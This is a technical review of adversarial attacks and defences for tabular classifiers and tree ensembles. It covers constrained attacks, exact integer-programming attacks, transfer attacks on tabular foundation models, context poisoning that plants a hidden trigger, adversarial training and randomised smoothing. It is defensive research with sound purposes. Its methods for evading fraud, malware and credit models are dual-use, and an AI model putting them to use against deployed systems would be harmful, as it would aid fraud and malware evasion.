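In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to build a public benchmark with more than 200 models. It covers the four earlier tasks and malware detection, which has 24,222 features. All five architectures kept at least 93% accuracy on malware. The researchers call these models completely robust, but each rule involves most of the features, which makes valid changes hard to find. A longer search might still break them, as it did two botnet models that had seemed at least partly robust.

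The benchmark also tests whether synthetic training data helps. The researchers trained models on equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, with the synthetic rows generated by six methods. Of these, CTGAN trains one network to generate rows and another to distinguish them from real ones. GOGGLE learns which columns depend on each other. Cutmix takes half the features from one row and half from another row of the same class. The table gives robust accuracy on the phishing dataset, in percent, for models trained without adversarial examples.

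| Added data | TabTransformer | RLN | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 10.8 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| CTGAN | 25.3 | 21.9 | 69.3 | 94.8 |
| Cutmix | 1.8 | 8.6 | 39.7 | 89.3 |
| GOGGLE | 4.9 | 3.9 | 74.5 | 89.6 |

CTGAN helped all four models, while GOGGLE helped two and hurt two. On the credit data, none of the six methods raised RLN's robust accuracy above 0.5%. When combined with adversarial training, Cutmix, the simplest method, gave the best result in 7 of 20 combinations of model and task, more than any other method.

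TabNet's jump to 94.8% overstates its improvement, because the benchmark measures robustness only on phishing addresses and the version trained with CTGAN data labels most addresses as phishing. Its accuracy over both classes is 69.9%, which means it wrongly flags about 60% of legitimate addresses. The GOGGLE version balances the two classes better, with 85.1% accuracy over both and false alarms on about 23% of legitimate addresses, up from about 5% with no added data. On the intensive-care task, several TabNet models score 100% because they predict death for every patient. No attack can change the answer of a model that always gives the same one, so robust accuracy on one class should be reported with the false-alarm rate.

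### Does robustness without rules predict robustness with them?

Simonetto and colleagues also attacked every model with a version of CAA that ignores the relations between features. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, that some of the models kept under each version.

| Task and model | No attack | Rule-blind attack | Rule-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
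| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 73.1 | 5.3 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |

The rule-blind attack looks weak because the benchmark counts rule-breaking records as failures. Most studies of tabular attacks don't check for rule-breaking and would count the same records as successes, which can make a model look too fragile. In an extreme case from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the label-only attack HopSkipJump set a column that encodes a person's state to values as high as 247,739. Ignoring the rules can therefore make a robustness score too high or too low, depending on how the study treats invalid records.

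Across models trained without adversarial examples, the correlation between accuracy against the rule-blind attack and accuracy against the rule-aware attack was 0.15 on the credit data and 0.62 on the intensive care data. Among adversarially trained models, it was 0.76 and 0.91. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that there is no relation under standard training, which is too strong for the intensive care data. On the credit data, the rule-blind attack almost never produced a valid record, so the accuracy that models kept against it was their ordinary accuracy. The correlation of 0.76 therefore shows only that adversarially trained models with higher ordinary accuracy also resisted the rule-aware attack better.

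### Norms or rules?

Plain norms are useful because anyone can apply them to any table without knowing what the columns mean. Another laboratory can repeat the test with the same ε, and the dual-norm formula and most robustness proofs require a norm. However, results are comparable only when the table and scaling are the same.

Rules need far more preparation. Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets from real applications with two classes and known relations between features. They wrote their own rules for the credit data and froze 19 features that the lender controls. Another team might freeze different features and get a different robust accuracy from the same model. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial fraud, still describes TabularBench as the closest general-purpose benchmark.

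Programs can also extract rules from data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes an attack called CaFA, which mines the table for values that never occur together. It perturbs each feature according to its type, then uses a logic solver to check the altered record. If the record breaks a rule, CaFA changes some features again until every rule holds.

Mined rules can miss real constraints or impose false ones. If the program misses the link between amount, term and instalment, impossible applications will be counted as successful attacks. If no applicant under 25 in the training data borrowed more than 20,000 dollars, the program may forbid such a loan even though it is allowed, and the classifier will look more robust than it is. Written rules can also conflict. Simonetto and colleagues warn that boundary rules that contradict relation rules can lead to invalid examples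 at large budgets.

Recent network security papers acknowledge the need for feature rules more often than they apply them. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) argues that a realistic test must separate the features an attacker controls from those derived by software or fixed by a network protocol, but its attacks use L-infinity budgets. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) allows the attacker to change every feature and lists this as a limitation.

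Attackers may not know the rules either. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sets out ten threat models, and in half of them the attacker doesn't know the rules. A lender, for example, may compute extra features that applicants never see, and can quarantine any record whose columns disagree. This check is a simple defence against attackers who don't know the rules, and the results for rule-blind attacks suggest that it would stop most of the altered credit records. It doesn't stop CAA, which produces records that pass the check.

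A record can also be valid without coming from a plausible attacker. The intensive-care task tests whether an attack can make a patient who will die look likely to survive. Its rules keep the medical readings consistent with each other, but following them doesn't show that anyone has both a motive to alter those readings and the access to do it.

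## How robust are tree ensembles and tabular foundation models?

Most attacks on tabular data described so far targeted neural networks, but many tabular classifiers are ensembles of decision trees. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, deep networks often match boosted trees on such data but rarely outperform them.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether income is below 0.53. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a score. A random forest averages the scores of many separately trained trees. A boosted ensemble, such as one built with the XGBoost library, adds up the scores of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

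A tree ensemble's score stays constant as long as no split test changes its result, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An applicant whose income is a few dollars below a split threshold could still get a different decision by earning slightly more.

### The distance to a leaf

Suppose a tree uses two min-max scaled features, income and debt, and predicts "repay" in two leaves:

- Leaf A covers incomes of at least 0.56, whatever the debt.
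- Leaf B covers incomes from 0.53 up to 0.56 with a debt of at most 0.36.

The tree predicts "default" for everyone else, including an applicant with an income of 0.50 and a debt of 0.40.

Each leaf covers a box because it sets a lower limit, an upper limit or both on each feature it uses. An attacker can enter the box by moving each feature that is outside its limits to the nearest limit and leaving the others alone. This is the smallest possible change under all three norms, but its size depends on the norm.

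| Leaf | Change to income | Change to debt | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | +0.03 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Leaf A is nearest in L1, and leaf B is nearest in L2 and L-infinity. With a budget of 0.05, an L2 or L-infinity attacker can reach "repay", but an L1 attacker cannot.

For a single tree, a program can find the smallest perturbation that changes the label by computing the distance from the input to every leaf with a different label and taking the minimum. This is harder for an ensemble because the score depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because the leaves cover regions of the input space that don't overlap.

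### Exact attacks by integer programming

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found a way to search these combinations without listing them. They wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear:

1. Each threshold question has a variable p, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
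2. Ordering constraints keep the answers consistent. An income below 0.53 is also below 0.56, so the first p cannot be larger than the second.
3. Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the altered input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Within a tree these variables add up to 1, and further constraints tie them to the answers along each path.
4. The scores of the chosen leaves must add up to a total that changes the label.
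5. The solver looks for the solution with the smallest distance from the original input.

The distance can be a linear function of the answers because they determine how far each feature has to move. If p₁ and p₂ are the answers for the income thresholds 0.53 and 0.56, the change to the applicant's income is 0.06 − 0.03p₁ − 0.03p₂, which equals 0, 0.03 or 0.06. For L2, the program minimises the squared distance, and income contributes 0.0036 − 0.0009p₁ − 0.0027p₂. For L-infinity, the program needs one more variable, which must be at least as large as every feature's change.

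An exact solver can also prove that no adversarial example exists, by showing that the program has no solution, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out. A failed gradient search can't prove this. The solver can be slow in the worst case, but Kantchelian and his co-authors found its running times acceptable on common models. They also wrote a faster, approximate attack that changes one feature at a time.

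One study compared tree ensembles with logistic regressions, a support vector machine and two neural networks on handwritten digits. Boosted trees and random forests were as accurate as the other models, but consistently took the smallest perturbations to fool. The researchers contrasted this with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, which attributes adversarial vulnerability to linearity, because boosted trees are extremely non-linear and yet were easier to fool than the networks. A model therefore doesn't have to be linear to be fragile, but the comparison covers only one image task and models from 2015. Part of the gap could also come from the attacks, because the solver used on trees finds the smallest perturbation that works, while a search on a deep network usually finds only an upper bound on it.

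### How hard is the exact problem under each norm?

For general tree ensembles, the exact problem is hard under every norm. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as trees. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree that scores 1 if the clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, the total is 13 if all are true and at most 12 − 13 = −1 otherwise. Deciding whether any input gets a positive score would therefore solve the puzzle.

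The choice of norm matters for stumps, which are trees with a single split. Suppose an ensemble of three stumps gives an applicant a score of 1.0, and the label flips if the score falls below 0.

| Feature | Distance to threshold | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Debt | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Loan amount | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Under L-infinity, each feature can change by up to the full budget regardless of changes to the others, so a program can find the worst change to each feature separately and add up the effects. A budget of 0.05 is enough to cross the thresholds for debt and loan amount, which lowers the score by 1.05.

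Under L1, all features share one budget. With a budget of 0.10, an attacker might start with income, which lowers the score most, both in total and per unit of change, but the remaining 0.04 is too little to cross another threshold. The attack succeeds only by changing debt and loan amount, which together use the whole budget. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. L2 gives the same problem with squared distances as the weights.

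*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every Lp norm with p strictly between 0 and infinity, including L1 and L2. For L-infinity, it cites Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), who treat each feature separately. Under an L0 limit, each changed feature counts as 1 regardless of the size of the change, so an attacker of a stump ensemble changes the features that lower the score most.

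That shortcut fails for full trees, where reaching a better leaf may require changing several features. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) considers "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature are so far apart that no permitted change can cross two of them. Even for these ensembles, verification is NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2 perturbations.

These are worst-case results, and practical methods exist. For large-spread ensembles, the 2024 paper gives knapsack algorithms that run in manageable time if the numbers involved are not too large or too precise. For stumps, the 2020 paper uses dynamic programming to get a faster but incomplete test, which never certifies an unsafe input as safe but may fail to certify a safe one. A model that is hard to verify is not necessarily hard to attack, since an attacker needs only one perturbation that works.

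### Training trees to resist attacks

Ordinary training chooses the split that best separates the training data, even if many rows lie close to the threshold. For example, a split on debt might classify all ten applicants correctly, with six of them within 0.05 of the threshold. A split on income might misclassify one applicant but have none within 0.05 of its threshold. Ordinary training would choose the debt split. But if an attacker can change each feature by 0.05, the debt split gets six applicants wrong, while the income split still gets only one wrong.

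In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues proposed choosing the splits that perform best in this worst case under an L-infinity budget. That year, Andriushchenko and Hein also trained boosted stumps to minimise their exact worst-case loss under L-infinity. For full trees, they minimised an upper bound on that loss.

L-infinity training gives some protection against L1 attacks. A perturbation's L1 norm is never smaller than its L-infinity norm, so a prediction that is safe against every L-infinity change of up to 0.05 is also safe against every L1 change of up to 0.05. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger L1 budgets. With an L1 budget of 0.20, an attacker could change a single feature, such as income, by four times the limit used in training.

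Kantchelian and colleagues instead used adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they attacked the current ensemble and added the altered digits to its training data, more than 11 million in all. The final ensemble was the most robust model in their comparison and lost no accuracy. However, they trained it against L0 attacks, and *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* reports that this made it weaker against L1 and L2 attacks. This is probably because L0 distance doesn't measure how far a feature moves, so the training does nothing to keep thresholds away from the data. An attacker may have to change more pixels than before, but each only slightly.

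### How tabular foundation models predict

A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained mostly on synthetic tables. It classifies the rows of a new table using labelled example rows, called the context, without updating its weights. TabPFN v2, a widely used model, accepts up to about 10,000 context rows and 500 features.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for simple rules that reproduce these predictions on 49 datasets. For TabPFNv2, the best rule is a weighted vote among the labels of the few context rows that receive most of the model's attention at a late layer. This rule is 80.4% accurate, compared with 85.4% for the full model. For TabICLv2, another model, the best rule averages the internal representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. It is 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for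 the full model.

Both rules compare a new row with labelled ones, so an attacker can try to make the row resemble the wrong class inside the model. Unlike trees, these models also have gradients an attacker can use.

### Attacks that obey the table's rules

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* applies CAA, the rule-obeying attack described earlier, to TabPFNv2 and the first version of TabICL. The paper sets a budget of 0.5 without specifying the norm. CAA's original tests used an L2 budget of 0.5, but this paper's update formula uses the sign of the gradient, as an L-infinity attack does.

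The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the attack on the class that the attacker wants to hide, such as phishing addresses.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

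The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost. The paper concludes that they are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models, but this is true only in comparison with the most robust specialised models. On the credit data, the specialised network STG kept 52.6% accuracy, while two others, RLN and TabNet, each kept less than 1%.

Some of these figures probably overstate robustness. On phishing, running CAA's genetic search for 200 generations instead of 50 more than halved both foundation models' accuracy under attack. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference, so search length limited the attack more than the perturbation budget did. Each change lowered accuracy on the intensive-care data, but neither had much effect on the credit data. Testing with gradients alone would have overstated robustness even more. On phishing, TabICL kept 82.9%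 accuracy against CAPGD, the gradient part of CAA, but only 20.2% against the full attack.

CAPGD cannot attack trees, so the genetic search was the only attack used on the tree ensembles. An exact test might be possible for the intensive-care task, because all its rules are linear, so an integer program could in principle include them.

### Do the attacks transfer?

The researchers also tested each model on the altered records they had made to attack the others. The next table shows the percentage accuracy that the tree ensembles kept. The last column gives their accuracy on the records made against whichever other model yielded the most effective attack.

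| Task and target | Attacked directly | From TabPFNv2 | From TabICL | Best other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, random forest | 27.5 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 6.5 (VIME) |
| Credit, XGBoost | 10.3 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 (VIME) |
| Phishing, random forest | 48.3 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 76.3 (RLN) |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 16.3 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 46.6 (TabTransformer) |
| Intensive care, random forest | 11.0 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 11.9 (TabNet) |
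| Intensive care, XGBoost | 35.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 60.8 (TabTransformer) |

On the credit data, the direct attack reduced the random forest's accuracy to 27.5%, but records made to fool the VIME network reduced it to 6.5%. The direct attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples, and most of the forest's apparent advantage over XGBoost on this task disappears.

The foundation models were the best source in only one of the six cases, XGBoost on intensive care. They are convenient for an attacker because they work as substitutes without any training, though the attacker does need suitable context rows. On the credit data, records made on a copy of TabPFNv2 with the target's exact context cut the target's accuracy from 59.6% to 9.2%. With different rows from the same source, accuracy fell to 32.6%, and with a tenth of the target's context, it fell to 46.0%. Keeping the context secret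 therefore helped, but much less on the intensive-care data, where the corresponding accuracies were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

### An L-infinity test with a noise control

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested TabICL, XGBoost and the newer TabPFN-2.5 on two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate each model's predicted probabilities, ran PGD on the imitation and submitted the altered rows to the real model. The imitation is smooth, so it provides the gradient that a tree ensemble lacks. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations per feature.

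Random noise with the same budget served as a comparison. The gap between the attack and the noise shows how much the attack's choice of direction adds to its effect. On CIC-IDS2017, the largest gap was 38.0 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 for XGBoost. On N-BaIoT, the largest gaps were 54.3 and 52.0 points, respectively.

For TabICL on N-BaIoT, the gap between the attack and random noise grew from 0.1 points at the smallest budget to 51.4 at the largest. On CIC-IDS2017, it shrank from 35.1 points to 0.6 over the same range, so at the largest budget random noise changed almost as many predictions as the attack did. A high success rate at a large budget can therefore mean only that the model is sensitive to any disturbance of that size.

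The attack did not require altered rows to be valid, so some may describe impossible traffic, and the success rates for valid records could be lower. However, an attack built against the models themselves might succeed more often than one built against imitations of them.

### Changes to the whole table

Most of the perturbations Biloš and colleagues tried alter the context, not the row to be classified. The exception, SVD burial, rescales the context and the test rows together. It finds the table's main directions of variation, shrinks the strongest quarter of them tenfold and enlarges the rest tenfold. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points for TabPFNv2, 5.0 for TabICLv2 and 11.1 for XGBoost, so the weakness is not specific to foundation models. The change is not bounded in any norm, and an attacker would need control of the entire table, which a loan applicant doesn't have.

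Context poisoning is a different threat, in which the attacker changes only the context. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports that altering ten of 2,000 rows was enough to plant a hidden trigger. Biloš and colleagues used the same kind of attack, with an L2 budget of 1, to cut TabPFNv2's accuracy by 4.7 points.

### Defending a model through its context

The context also gives defenders something to change without retraining the model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* proposes adversarial in-context learning, which works as follows:

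1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as context.
3. Replace that part with the altered rows, but keep their correct labels.
4. Repeat for the other parts, for up to 20 rounds, always starting each attack from the original rows so that the changes don't accumulate.

The comparison defence, adversarial fine-tuning, changes the model's weights and keeps the original context. Both defences used CAA with a budget of 0.3, and the test attack had a budget of 0.5. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy under CAA.

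| Model and task | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Altered context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, credit | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, credit | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

The altered context cost little ordinary accuracy. The largest drop across both classes was about two percentage points, for TabICL on intensive care.

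The gains depend on using a strong attack to build the context. When the researchers built it with CAPGD instead of CAA, TabPFNv2's accuracy on phishing rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA. Fine-tuning with a gradient attack did better in this case, at 31.8%, so the paper's claim that the new defence always wins is wrong.

Specialised networks with adversarial training can do better still. Under attack, TabTransformer kept 69.9% accuracy on credit, STG 89.8% on phishing and RLN 66.6% on intensive care. But adversarial training is less reliable. It left STG with only 16.7% accuracy on the credit class before any attack, whereas neither foundation model collapsed on any task.

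The researchers also prove that their procedure eventually stops changing the context, but the proof assumes that each replacement lowers the loss under attack on average. Even if that holds, the final context may not be robust. The evidence for the defence is therefore the test results, which come from an attack search of only 100 generations. Longer searches did far more damage to the undefended models on the phishing dataset, so the defended models need to be tested against them too.

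## Does protection under one norm carry over to the others?

Protection carries over only at a reduced size. If no L2 change of up to 1 can flip a prediction, no L-infinity change of up to 1/√d can flip it either, because every such change has an L2 size of at most 1. The table shows how much protection a guarantee of size 1 gives under each norm for a series of 100 steps.

| Proved safe up to | L1 reach | L2 reach | L-infinity reach |
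|---|---|---|---|
| L1 of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| L2 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| L-infinity of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L-infinity guarantee of 1 in the last row looks best, but it is very hard to get because it has to cover total deviations of up to 100. A more realistic guarantee of 0.1 per step ensures protection only against L1 changes of up to 0.1, a tenth the size of the single-step spike in the first table of norms.

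### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done its worst to every training example:

minimise over θ the sum of [maximise loss(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε]

The inner problem is the bounded attack, and the outer one is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate:

1. Take a batch of training examples and run PGD on each against the current weights.
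2. Compute the loss on the altered examples, keeping their original labels.
3. Update the weights to lower that loss.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, since the weights have changed.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 3. The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation, so the program can treat that perturbation as fixed. However, the theorem requires the exact worst perturbation, and PGD only approximates it.

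Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes eleven gradient computations per update instead of one. *DeepTrust* (2025), on Android malware, reduces this computation by adapting Shafahi and colleagues' faster method to binary (0 or 1) features. For such features, the L1 and L0 distances both equal the number of flipped features, and an L-infinity budget below 1 allows no valid change.

Data augmentation requires even less computation. Han (2025) developed five augmentation methods in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, and the most demanding one adds 14.07% to the computation. Han reports that an ensemble of all five defends better than adversarial training with PGD.

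### What it costs in ordinary accuracy

Robust image classifiers are much less accurate on unaltered images than standard ones. For ImageNet and an L-infinity budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust models with 50% to 84% accuracy on unaltered images, against 93.58% for its reference model. The gap remains substantial when the benchmark compares models of the same architecture.

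Recent studies of time-series and tabular classifiers report smaller losses in ordinary accuracy from robustness training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, fine-tuning made the network more robust and also raised its ordinary accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the perturbed windows supplemented scarce training data. Fine-tuning a trained network also worked better than adversarial training from the start.

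On peer-to-peer loans, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* reports that a transformer's accuracy on unaltered records was 82.4% with normal training, 84.6% after FGSM training, 82.8% after PGD training and 82.5% after training on a mixture of attacks. Its robustness figures are harder to believe, because after mixed training the transformer scored 86.5% on records altered by FGSM or PGD, four points more than on unaltered ones. This is not a worst-case score, since an attacker who may leave records unaltered can never raise a model's accuracy. The researchers may have made the altered records against a different model, or the alterations may reveal the labels. FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction, and a model trained on FGSM examples can learn to recognise that direction.

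Adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy on tabular data, as STG's collapse on the credit data showed. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* names this trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy as the method's main limitation, although the method remains the most common defence. One remedy, TRADES, splits the training loss into a term for accuracy on unaltered data and a term that penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and altered records. The weight on the second term sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

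### Cubes, diamonds and sparse changes

Training against one norm protects a region around each input, and the shape of that region depends on the norm. With two features, the region is a square for L-infinity and a diamond with its tips on the axes for L1. Over 100 time steps, a spike of 1 at a single step lies at a tip of the L1 region with a budget of 1, but far outside the L-infinity region with a budget of 0.1. A shift of 0.1 at every step lies at a corner of that L-infinity region, but far outside the L1 region. A model can therefore be robust throughout one region and still fail in parts of the other.

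Training against one norm can even reduce robustness to perturbations that norm doesn't cover. By the dual-norm formula, L-infinity training of a linear classifier penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours relying on a few inputs. L1 training penalises the largest absolute weight, which favours relying on many. The two 100-step classifiers from earlier, each with a margin of 0.4, show the effect.

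| Classifier | Margin left after L-infinity attack of 0.04 | Margin left after L1 attack of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

L-infinity training favors the second classifier, which can misclassify an input if a single reading changes, while L1 training favors the first, which can misclassify an input if every reading shifts slightly.

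Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, for some data, no classifier resists both attacks. Their data have one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 100 weak features, each averaging 0.2 in the positive class and −0.2 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 20 or −20 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.4 can shift every weak feature from one class average to the other, but cannot change the sign of the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2.

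If the L-infinity attacker alters the positive examples and the L1 attacker alters the negative ones, both groups end up with a strong feature that usually indicates the positive class and weak features that lean negative. The two groups then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier's error rate is at least 50%, no better than that of a model that always gives the same answer.

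The proof assumes budgets large enough to move features from one class to the other. With smaller budgets, a classifier may be able to resist both kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their data are much simpler than real data. Still, their example resembles a loan table with one dominant column and many weak ones more than it resembles a photograph.

### Training against several norms at once

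Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against several attacks. The "max" strategy attacks each training example under every norm and keeps the version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the versions. Both multiply the computation needed for training by the number of norms.

Their experiments used images and are now dated. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1, a network trained only against L-infinity had 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but 16.4% when the attacker could choose either norm for each image. Against that same attacker, training only against L1 gave 53.1% and the "max" strategy gave 61.1%. Without any trade-off between the norms, one network could have reached 66.2%.

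An attacker can also split the budget between an L-infinity change and an L1 change. This never helps against a linear classifier, because the effect on the score is a weighted average of the two separate attacks' effects and cannot exceed the larger. It helped only slightly against the CIFAR-10 network, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the norms in a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes the best L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps from the current perturbation, projects each result onto the budget for its norm, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

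| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All, "max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All, "avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Protection from L-infinity training carried over well to L2 attacks but poorly to L1 attacks. Compared with L-infinity training, multi steepest descent (MSD) lowered accuracy under L-infinity attacks by less than three points and raised it under L1 attacks by 37 points. The L1 figures may be too high because they predate the stronger L1 attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2021.

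The L1-trained network was not robust even to L1 attacks. It resisted L1 PGD reasonably well, but gradient-free attacks broke it, so training had masked the gradient that PGD relies on. Tramèr and Boneh found the same problem in networks trained on MNIST digits, and traced it to filters that ignore a pixel until it exceeds a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and an L-infinity perturbation is too small to raise them above the threshold. An L1 perturbation can be large enough, but there is no gradient for the attack to use in choosing which pixels to raise. One-hot columns are also mostly zero, so tabular networks could develop the same thresholds, and anyone training them against several norms should also test them with gradient-free attacks.

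*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* tests carry-over on tabular data on a small scale. Besides FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, it includes tests labelled S&P, presumably salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a few features to extreme values. Training on FGSM or PGD examples did not markedly improve accuracy on these tests, which was 79% to 82%, close to that of the normally trained models. This is consistent with the geometry but is weak support for it, because the noise did little damage. The transformer's accuracy without any attack was only 82.4%, so training could recover at most a few points. An L1 attack that chose the most damaging features would be a better test.

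### Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise

Adversarial training leaves open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Randomised smoothing gives a proof instead, though one that holds only with high probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any base classifier into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of every copy.
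2. Classify each copy with the base classifier.
3. Return the most common label.
4. From the counts, compute a value p that the true probability of this label almost certainly exceeds.
5. Convert p into a certified radius.

For two classes, the certified L2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With more classes, it is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound for the top class and p_B an upper bound for the runner-up.

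The proof finds the worst-case base classifier among all those that give the top class a probability p under noise. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation δ. Moving the input by δ towards that boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). This is the largest L2 radius that p alone can justify, because beyond it the prediction would change for some base classifier with the same p.

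With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The estimate of p has to be cautious, so the radius is calculated from a lower bound. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, that bound is about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius falls to about 0.56. More copies bring the radius closer to 0.64 but require more computation for every prediction.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the base classifier has to classify noisy inputs. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were 67% accurate on ImageNet with noise of σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

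### Eight features, 150 steps or 3,072 pixel values

Dividing the L2 radius of 0.64 by √d gives the L-infinity radius that it implies.

| Input | Entries | Implied L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Short table row | 8 | 0.23 |
| Time series | 150 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.01 |

The twentyfold advantage of tables over images assumes the same σ and p for both, which the data may not allow. Noise of 0.5 on a min-max scaled column is half the column's range. If approval depends mainly on income, such noise will push many applicants across the threshold, which will lower p and shrink the radius.

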